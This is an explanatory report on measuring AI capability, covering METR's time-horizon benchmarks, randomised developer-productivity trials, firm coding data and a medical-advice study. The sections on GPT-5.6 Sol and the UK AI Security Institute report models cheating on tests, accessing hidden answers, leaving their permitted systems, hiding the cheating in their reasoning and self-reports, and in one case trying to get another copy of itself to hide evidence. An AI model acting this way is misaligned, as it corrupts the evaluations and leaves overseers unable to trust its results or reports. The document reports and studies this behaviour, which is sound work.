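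Real curves are often flatter, which makes the difference larger. According to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts (tdo, 2025), METR's original 50% horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. These figures imply that GPT-5's odds of success fell by about 43% each time task length doubled. If the same curve held for very short tasks, its 90% horizon would be about 9 minutes and its 99% horizon about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks and the result would be too sensitive to broken ones.

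For someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, the 80% time horizon is therefore more useful than the better-known 50% one, though the agent is still expected to fail one in five tasks of that length.

A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may still succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, two-thirds of the variance in its results came from differences between tasks. By the formula for repeated runs given earlier, a thousand runs per task instead of six would reduce the standard error by only about 4%, so METR needs more tasks to measure a horizon much more precisely.

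### New tasks, new horizons

In January 2026 METR introduced a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It had 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 long tasks instead of 14. Some models' horizons changed a lot, even though the models themselves were the same. GPT-5 went from 137 minutes to 214, a rise of 56%. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes to 4.

Because these figures moved in opposite directions, the apparent rate of progress changed too. GPT-5's horizon was about 15 times the older model's on the old suite and more than 50 times on the new one. The two models came out 21 months apart, so the horizon doubled every 5.3 months on the old tasks and every 3.7 months on the new ones. METR's published trends use many more models, so this two-model comparison exaggerates the effect of any one change, but it shows that the measured rate of progress depends partly on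 the tasks chosen.

METR revised its results a second time on 3 March 2026, after finding a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following chance patterns too closely. The correction cut recent models' values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12, 11 days after METR added the model to its page. Its 80% horizon rose from 63 minutes to 70. The corrected curve was steeper, so the two horizons moved closer together.

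If horizons double every four months, a 17% cut amounts to only about one month of progress. The uncertainty that remained after the correction was far larger.

### Too few long tasks

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or about 15 months of progress if time horizons double every four months.

METR calculates an interval by bootstrapping. It draws many random sets of tasks from its collection, fits the curve again to each set and sees how widely the estimates vary. They vary little when plenty of tasks lie on both sides of the horizon. But Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so there was little evidence of where it would start to fail. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to something like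 8 or 20 hours.

On an ordinary benchmark, the best models' scores bunch together near 100%. A time horizon has no such ceiling, so when the tasks become too easy for the models, the estimate becomes unstable and may rise sharply, which a casual reader could mistake for a sudden acceleration. Lee says this noise made it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

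The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 overstates the doubt about whether it is better than the previous leader, GPT-5.2. The interval's lower end is below GPT-5.2's estimated horizon of about 6 hours, but both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison could show that one was ahead even if neither horizon was known precisely.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added no more models to that version of the chart.

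Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to time. The hardest task in the suite took people about 30 hours. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing four people on each of 31 such tasks would cost about $1 million. Also, few experienced programmers would want to spend a month on one task.

### When the human times are wrong

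Even in the existing suite, METR had no valid measured human time for 29% of tasks, usually because too few people succeeded at them, so it used an expert's estimate instead. It then treats every human time, measured or estimated, as exact in its analysis.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of those who finished understate the difficulty of a task that others failed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

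However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, partly because the formula uses a logarithm. If every human time is twice what METR recorded, every horizon doubles, and the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, which the published data cannot rule out. In that case, the people who did the short tasks would have taken longer on the long ones than METR recorded, and the newer models' horizons would be too low.

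METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by fitting a curve whose shape was determined by data from 26 models. They found that the assumption roughly held except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely increased. An AI system that can do a 2-minute task in METR's suite can therefore probably do a 30-minute one too. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

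So a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller gain in ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. By Lee's figures, the leading models' horizon went from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Most of that increase falls in the flat stretch, so the chart may overstate how much models improved in those 21 months. Nguyen and Fithian's work casts doubt on whether equal steps on the chart represent equal gains in ability, though they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

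### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different horizons from the same runs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

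METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted those runs as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

Each method assumes something different about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Marking the cheating runs as failures assumes that it would have failed, though it may have cheated on some tasks that it could have done honestly. Marking them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded every time. Discarding them removed all the data on several long tasks that were among the most informative. If a model tends to cheat on tasks that are hard to do honestly, discarding those runs will also make it look more capable than it is.

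The invented example from earlier shows how a minority of runs can have such a large effect. Suppose the agent has the same honest successes as before, but some of the runs marked as failures were cheating:

| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 8 hours | 20 | 15 | 25 |
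| 16 hours | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The agent cheated in 47 of 300 runs, or 16%. Its 50% horizon is 4 hours if the tester counts those runs as failures, about 6 if the tester discards them, and about 16 if the tester counts them as successes. The 80% horizon stays near 1 hour whether cheating counts as failure or success, because the agent didn't cheat on the shortest tasks. Cheating on long tasks affects the 50% horizon most, and METR has the fewest tasks of that length.

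For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest time-horizon estimate was at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, under the usual scoring, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6. That scoring also put it behind Claude Mythos Preview. Under the most generous scoring, it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

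METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still had to judge whether the model was dangerous, and decided from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. Those are reasonable grounds, but the test itself contributed little to the decision, and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, though OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information.

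The problem may have begun with an earlier model, GPT-5.4. Smith's AI-generated news article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, puts its horizon at 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if cheating counts. If that is right, counting cheating more than doubles the result.

### How testers find cheating

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found similar behaviour in its own tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports its results from July 2026 for five models on simulated cybersecurity tasks:

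| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. They looked up solutions online, went outside the systems they were supposed to work on, or tried to get answers from the test software. The institute uses "cheating" to describe what a model did, without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

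The differences between the OpenAI models may be due to chance. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, and the 95% interval of roughly 11% to 17% includes the rates for the other two. The institute found no clear link between capability and cheating, and attributes much of the difference to how developers train their models. Testers therefore can't apply the same correction to every model, or assume that the next model will cheat as often as the last.

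These rates are also lower bounds, because the institute used another AI model to look for cheating, and that model may have missed some. Asking the tested models wasn't a reliable way to find cheating, because in the institute's experiments they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Their written reasoning wasn't reliable either. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none in 87% of the runs where it cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40%.

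METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. If both the software and the reviewers miss a run in which the model cheated, it counts as an honest success, so the measured time horizon depends on the reviewers' skill as well as the model's.

A future model with less detected cheating would be easier to score, but the score might not be more accurate. METR warns that a large drop in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour.

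### One model, two harnesses, 37 points

METR also says the rate of cheating can depend on the wording of the task and the prompts in the harness. The harness can affect honest performance just as strongly. For example, on 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used features designed by OpenAI.

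Those features manage the model's context, which is the text available to it as it works. A long puzzle produces a long record of moves and results. Software can keep the useful parts of this record in the context so that the model can still use them later.

OpenAI said its model had saturated the benchmark. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, because every developer's model gets the same harness. That is fair to competitors, but it may understate what a model can do with a harness made for it. The higher score is more informative for a safety test, where the concern is what the model could do with good elicitation. For someone choosing a model for work, the most useful score is the one from the harness closest to their own.

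With the standard harness alone, the benchmark would have seemed to have more room for improvement than it did. The model missed 37% of the available score, which suggested it had a lot to learn, but OpenAI's features recovered almost all of that without any change to the model. The two scores came out on the same day, so the difference can't be progress over time.

METR tries to limit this problem by choosing a harness for each model. It tries several on a small set of practice tasks, adjusts for faults unrelated to ability, and then runs the main test. This makes the result a better guide to what each model can do, but when two models use different harnesses, part of the difference in their horizons may come from the harnesses.

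METR's runs should take about a day, but they often have to start again because the computing infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Runs can also end because the model has used up its token budget. Either problem could make the model look less able than it is, so reviewers have to catch it, as they do cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

### Longer tasks and questions of judgement

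METR replaced its chart on 20 November 2026, more than six months after it added the last model to the old one. The new post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evidence on whether models can speed up AI research and development. Its full title adds that their capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and a larger number of open-ended tasks.

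The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A working week is about 40 hours, which is beyond the old suite's 16-hour limit but well below the 270 hours that GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to reach in June when METR counted cheating as success. Because GPT-6 Astra is the newer model, this gap makes the 270-hour estimate, the highest of the three for Sol, look even less believable.

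Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful. A design may not have had to be useful to meet the bar, or the rating may describe a model's typical work while the finding reflects the staff's view of particular designs.

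As with SWE-bench, this is probably partly because developers train models on answers that a program can check. They can't easily do this for the choice of a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

The same lack of quick answers makes judgement hard to test. If a task has no definite answer, experts have to mark each attempt, and they may disagree and can't mark a thousand runs in a day. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, and that much more work was needed.

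METR can now measure longer tasks, but its measure works best for research tasks that a program can score. An accurate one-week horizon on such tasks wouldn't show whether a model could decide what to work on during that week.

### The horizon in real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, allows a rough comparison with real work. It estimates how often OpenAI's coding agents completed tasks for the company's own researchers. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

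METR's formula can turn these figures into horizons if we use the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. The curve through the two October figures reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours, and the March curve reaches it at about 50 minutes. The horizon therefore grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or doubled every five months, which is only somewhat slower than METR's trend.

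The level in OpenAI's data is much lower, however, at 2.2 hours. METR's working week is about 18 times as long. Part of the difference comes from how the two organisations count hours. METR's contractors are new to each task, and METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knows the project would finish much faster, perhaps up to ten times faster according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the factor were ten, METR's week would equal about four hours of that person's time, less than twice OpenAI's figure. The messiness of real work could easily explain the rest of the gap. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

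Naam is more critical. He estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from Epoch's Capabilities Index were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon increased much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

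OpenAI's published success rates are consistent with this. On the two-point curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. These figures are rough, because they extend the curves to tasks far shorter than those they were fitted to, but they suggest that OpenAI's agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. METR says that its own 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so its chart would not show this difference.

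Naam's strongest comparisons, though, rely on projections rather than horizons METR measured. The last 80% horizon on the old chart was about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, and an insider's head start could account for much of the difference.

OpenAI's data also have a selection effect. Researchers decide which tasks to give an agent, and they probably give it harder ones as they come to trust it, so the success rate could stay level while the agent improves. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, but they are tasks that nobody needed done.

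Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A manager who knew only the average success rate for tasks of a given length would underestimate the agents at monitoring and overestimate them at writing this code.

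## METR's developer trials: measuring the effect of AI on real work

An agent's success rate doesn't show how much time it saves the people who use it. A developer who gives an agent a one-hour task and gets back unusable code loses the time spent writing the request and checking the result, and still has an hour's work to do. Even a success saves little time if checking the code takes as long as writing it by hand. So METR has also run randomised trials, which measure how long developers take to finish their own work with and without AI.

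### Why a trial is more accurate, and slower

A benchmark tests the model without a developer, but in a trial, a developer decides when to use the model, corrects its mistakes and keeps working until the project's maintainers would accept the code. The measured time therefore includes fixing code that passes automated tests but that they would reject.

Comparing the tasks developers chose to do with AI against the rest would be misleading, because developers would choose AI for the tasks that suit it. If those tasks were also easier, they would have gone faster even without AI. When tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, any other differences between the two groups are due to chance, and an error bar can account for them.

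A trial takes time because a developer who has done a task once can't repeat it as if it were new. Each task therefore provides only one measurement, either with AI or without, and the trial needs many tasks because real ones vary a lot in length. METR's first trial took about 490 hours of skilled work, which comes to roughly $74,000 at the $150 an hour METR paid, excluding the cost of recruiting developers and analysing the results.

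### Slower, but sure they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.

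The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they could pick any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their own time, including any changes a reviewer asked for. The result is the percentage change in average time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

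Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the analysis corrected for this using the developers' earlier forecasts.

Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Source of the estimate | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
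| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

After doing the work, the developers changed their estimate of AI's effect by only four percentage points, which left it 39 points from the measured result. They could predict task times fairly well, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI. But they never learned how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse, so they lacked the clear feedback on AI's effect that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for trustworthy intuition.

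In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI had less to add because the developers knew their own projects so well, and that the models lacked unwritten knowledge about how those projects worked. They warn that the trial was too small to establish any of these causes firmly.

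The trial was also too narrow to show that AI slowed programmers in general. The same evidence suggests that someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code might have gained a lot. Becker and colleagues acknowledged this, and added that better models might soon help even the experts in the trial.

### A second trial that developers avoided

METR began a new trial in August 2025 to see whether that had happened. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

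| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither group's result by itself is clear evidence of a speed-up. The change from +19% to −18% is a little over twice its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

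METR's main worry is that the developers who took part were unrepresentative. More developers were now refusing to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. Those who expected AI to help them most had the strongest reason to decline.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

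To see how this lowers the estimate, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six.

| Tasks submitted | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 hours | 16 hours | −20% |
| Eight, withholding two that AI speeds up | 16 hours | 14 hours | −12.5% |
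| Six, withholding all four | 12 hours | 12 hours | 0% |

The coin flip can't fix this, because it assigns only the tasks that were submitted. The trial would correctly measure the effect of AI on the six submitted tasks as zero. Recruiting more developers who behaved the same way wouldn't change the result.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It attributes most of the refusals to higher expectations of AI, but thinks the lower rate contributed. The cut makes the two trials harder to compare, because part of the difference in their results may come from the people each rate attracted.

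The recorded task times had also become less reliable. In early 2025, a developer mostly worked alongside the AI on one task. By the end of the year, some were running several agents at once, or doing unrelated work while an agent ran. Developers found it hard to say how much time to record for a task when, for example, an agent worked on it for an hour and they spent ten minutes on it themselves.

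METR judged some other problems less serious. Some developers wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work wasn't quite comparable. Others tended to abandon tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one developer completed none of them. If people abandon the most tedious tasks, the tasks they finish without AI will be quicker than average, and AI will look less useful than it is.

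METR thinks these effects together probably make its estimate a lower bound on the speed-up. It also notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to judge the size of that error from METR's published data. AI cut the time by 6% across all tasks, and by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones AI had helped most, which raised the estimate to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. The submitted tasks can't show how much AI would have helped with the others, but the effect on those would have to be much larger for the overall speed-up to match what some developers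 claimed.

The trial also took about six months, during which Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The result is therefore an average over changing tools. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month that METR reported the result.

### Other ways to ask the question

METR's proposed remedies each solve one problem but have a drawback. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade people to comply, but they are expensive. Randomising by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing, would stop people withholding particular tasks. But more people would refuse to take part, because half of the participants would have to give up AI completely, and the results would be less precise, because the trial would compare two groups of a few dozen people instead of hundreds of tasks. Setting everyone the same task would also prevent withholding, but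 it would be less realistic than studying work that developers had chosen for themselves. METR also proposed studying records of AI use, continuing to build tests of agents, and designing better questionnaires.

In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026, METR tried to measure AI's effect on the speed of work separately from its effect on the value of that work. The distinction matters because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of eight works eight times as fast, but might never have thought the dashboard worth eight hours. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times across three differently worded questions.

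Working three times as fast means spending 67% less time on a task. For METR's returning developers, even the most favourable end of the interval was a 38% reduction. The survey covered later tools and other kinds of work, and people may have had in mind tasks they would never have attempted without AI, so some of the gap could be real. But METR has reasons to think the answers are too high. Its own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents put the gain in the value of their work at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

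The survey has its own selection effects, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Surveys are cheap and quick, and they can include staff at AI companies, where trials are hard to run. But they rely on people's own judgement of how AI affects their work, which was wrong in the first trial.

METR has since tested a version of the fixed-task design that nobody has a reason to refuse. In a pilot it reported on 30 November 2026, everyone used AI, but the model was randomly assigned. Participants had eight hours of active human work to make a model-training script run faster (METR, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

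This design measures the gain from one model to the next, so nobody has to work without AI. A developer could repeat it with each new model and, in principle, multiply the gains together. But it doesn't measure the gain from no AI to some AI, which the original trials set out to measure. The pilot also used a single task whose result a computer can time, the kind of work where models have improved most. METR published the pilot as a research note, with less review than its main studies.

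### What firms' records show

Researchers who use records of ordinary work don't have to persuade people to join a trial or to work without AI. The records also cover far more people than a trial does. But it is hard to work out what would have happened without AI, because people weren't randomly assigned to use it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target, in June 2025, of doubling engineers' output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, the patches that developers submit for review. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

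Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To account for this, he and his colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and divided that by the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If an adopter's output rose by 50% and those coworkers' rose by 20%, for example, the estimated effect would be 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, a 25% increase. Their main estimate was that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, multiplied output by 1.46, well below 2.09.

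Even that figure depends on the method, as estimates of the average effect after adoption ranged from 14% to 42%, and the lowest were not statistically significant. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, so productive people may have used AI more, rather than AI making them productive. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it set no limits on spending and had many new repositories. The gain was 12% in code from before 2022, which could have been chance, and 44% in newer code. That fits METR's first trial, where the projects averaged about ten years old.

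The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target based on counting pull requests gave them a reason to. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share that got written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but He and colleagues caution that this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain.

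Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. Their estimates combine the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone:

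| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines code with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one couldn't replace the other at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

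output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code and human effort are both 1, output is 1. If AI raises code to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code can't raise output above 1.26, because people still have to review, test and release the work.

Another large study, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), found the same bottleneck by comparing 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, developers wrote 30% more code and submitted 23% more pull requests, but the number of issues they finished didn't rise significantly. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Average review time rose from about 7 days to 10.5, and reviewers made 35% more comments, according to the study's figures in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

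These results are closer to METR's when METR's time savings are converted into output. A developer who needs 18% less time per task can finish 1.22 times as many tasks in the same hours (1/0.82), and one who needs 4% less can finish 1.04 times as many. METR's estimates are much nearer to the effect on releases and finished issues than to the effect on lines of code, though the match may be partly luck because the studies cover different people and tools.

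### Which outcome to measure

The amount of code developers write is the easiest measure of productivity to collect and probably the least reliable. In METR's first trial, developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. A company that counted lines would have recorded this slowdown as a large gain.

The time taken on a fixed list of tasks is a much better measure for a developer who wants to know whether a tool helps with today's work. It is little help in judging tasks that become worthwhile only because AI makes them quicker. It can also miss extra work for other people. If a developer saves an hour but a colleague spends an extra hour reviewing the code, the developer's timesheet shows a gain even though the company has saved no time overall.

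Finished work per engineer is therefore a more useful measure for a manager deciding how many engineers to hire, as long as reviewers are counted among the engineers and quality stays the same. Releases and closed issues come closer to measuring finished work, but they change more slowly, and a small fix counts the same as a major feature. The bottleneck may ease as automated review improves, and the extra code would then eventually produce more releases than it does now.

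Software has value only if someone uses it. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. Waiting a year might settle this, but developers would be using different tools by then.

AI companies and governments have a further interest, which is whether AI is speeding up the development of AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed this from inside the company. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution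 probably explained most of the increase. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

This is closer to what policymakers want to know than how long a developer takes to fix a bug, but it is harder to verify. There is no comparable version of Anthropic working without AI to measure it against. Part of the evidence for faster progress is a rise on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which depends on the benchmarks that the developer trials were meant to improve on. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its estimate.

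## Medical advice: a model tested alone and a model used by patients

The developers in METR's trials knew their projects well and could reject bad code. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually knows much less about medicine than the model, but still has to decide which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to believe. A test leaves out both decisions if it gives the model a complete description of the case and then grades the model's answer.

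Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much this matters. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Oxford-led trial collected data between August and October 2024. The preprint appeared in April 2025 and the journal version in February 2026.

### Ten illnesses and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

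The participants, all adults in the UK, imagined they were the patient. They chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. A response counted as right on conditions if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

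The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. In a third version, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each model in turn.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
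| Person using their usual sources | about 47% | no significant difference from people using a model |

The 47% is an estimate from the paper's odds ratio. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people using their usual sources as for people using a model. If a third of the people using a model succeeded, their odds were 1 to 2, so the control group's odds were 0.88 to 1, or about 47%. According to the paper's abstract, the people using models were "no better than the control group", but they were significantly worse at naming conditions.

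The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people in identifying conditions, because a longer list is more likely to contain a match, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. List length can't explain the gap in choosing a course of action, because models and people both had to pick one of five options. When tested alone, GPT-4o chose correctly 64.7% of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than the people who used it.

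GPT-4o users were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes. A developer relying on their opinion would have concluded that the model was helping.

### Where the right answer got lost

During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 69% of the time on average, down from 95% when they had the full scenario. People included one in their own answers only about a third of the time, so more than half of the total drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

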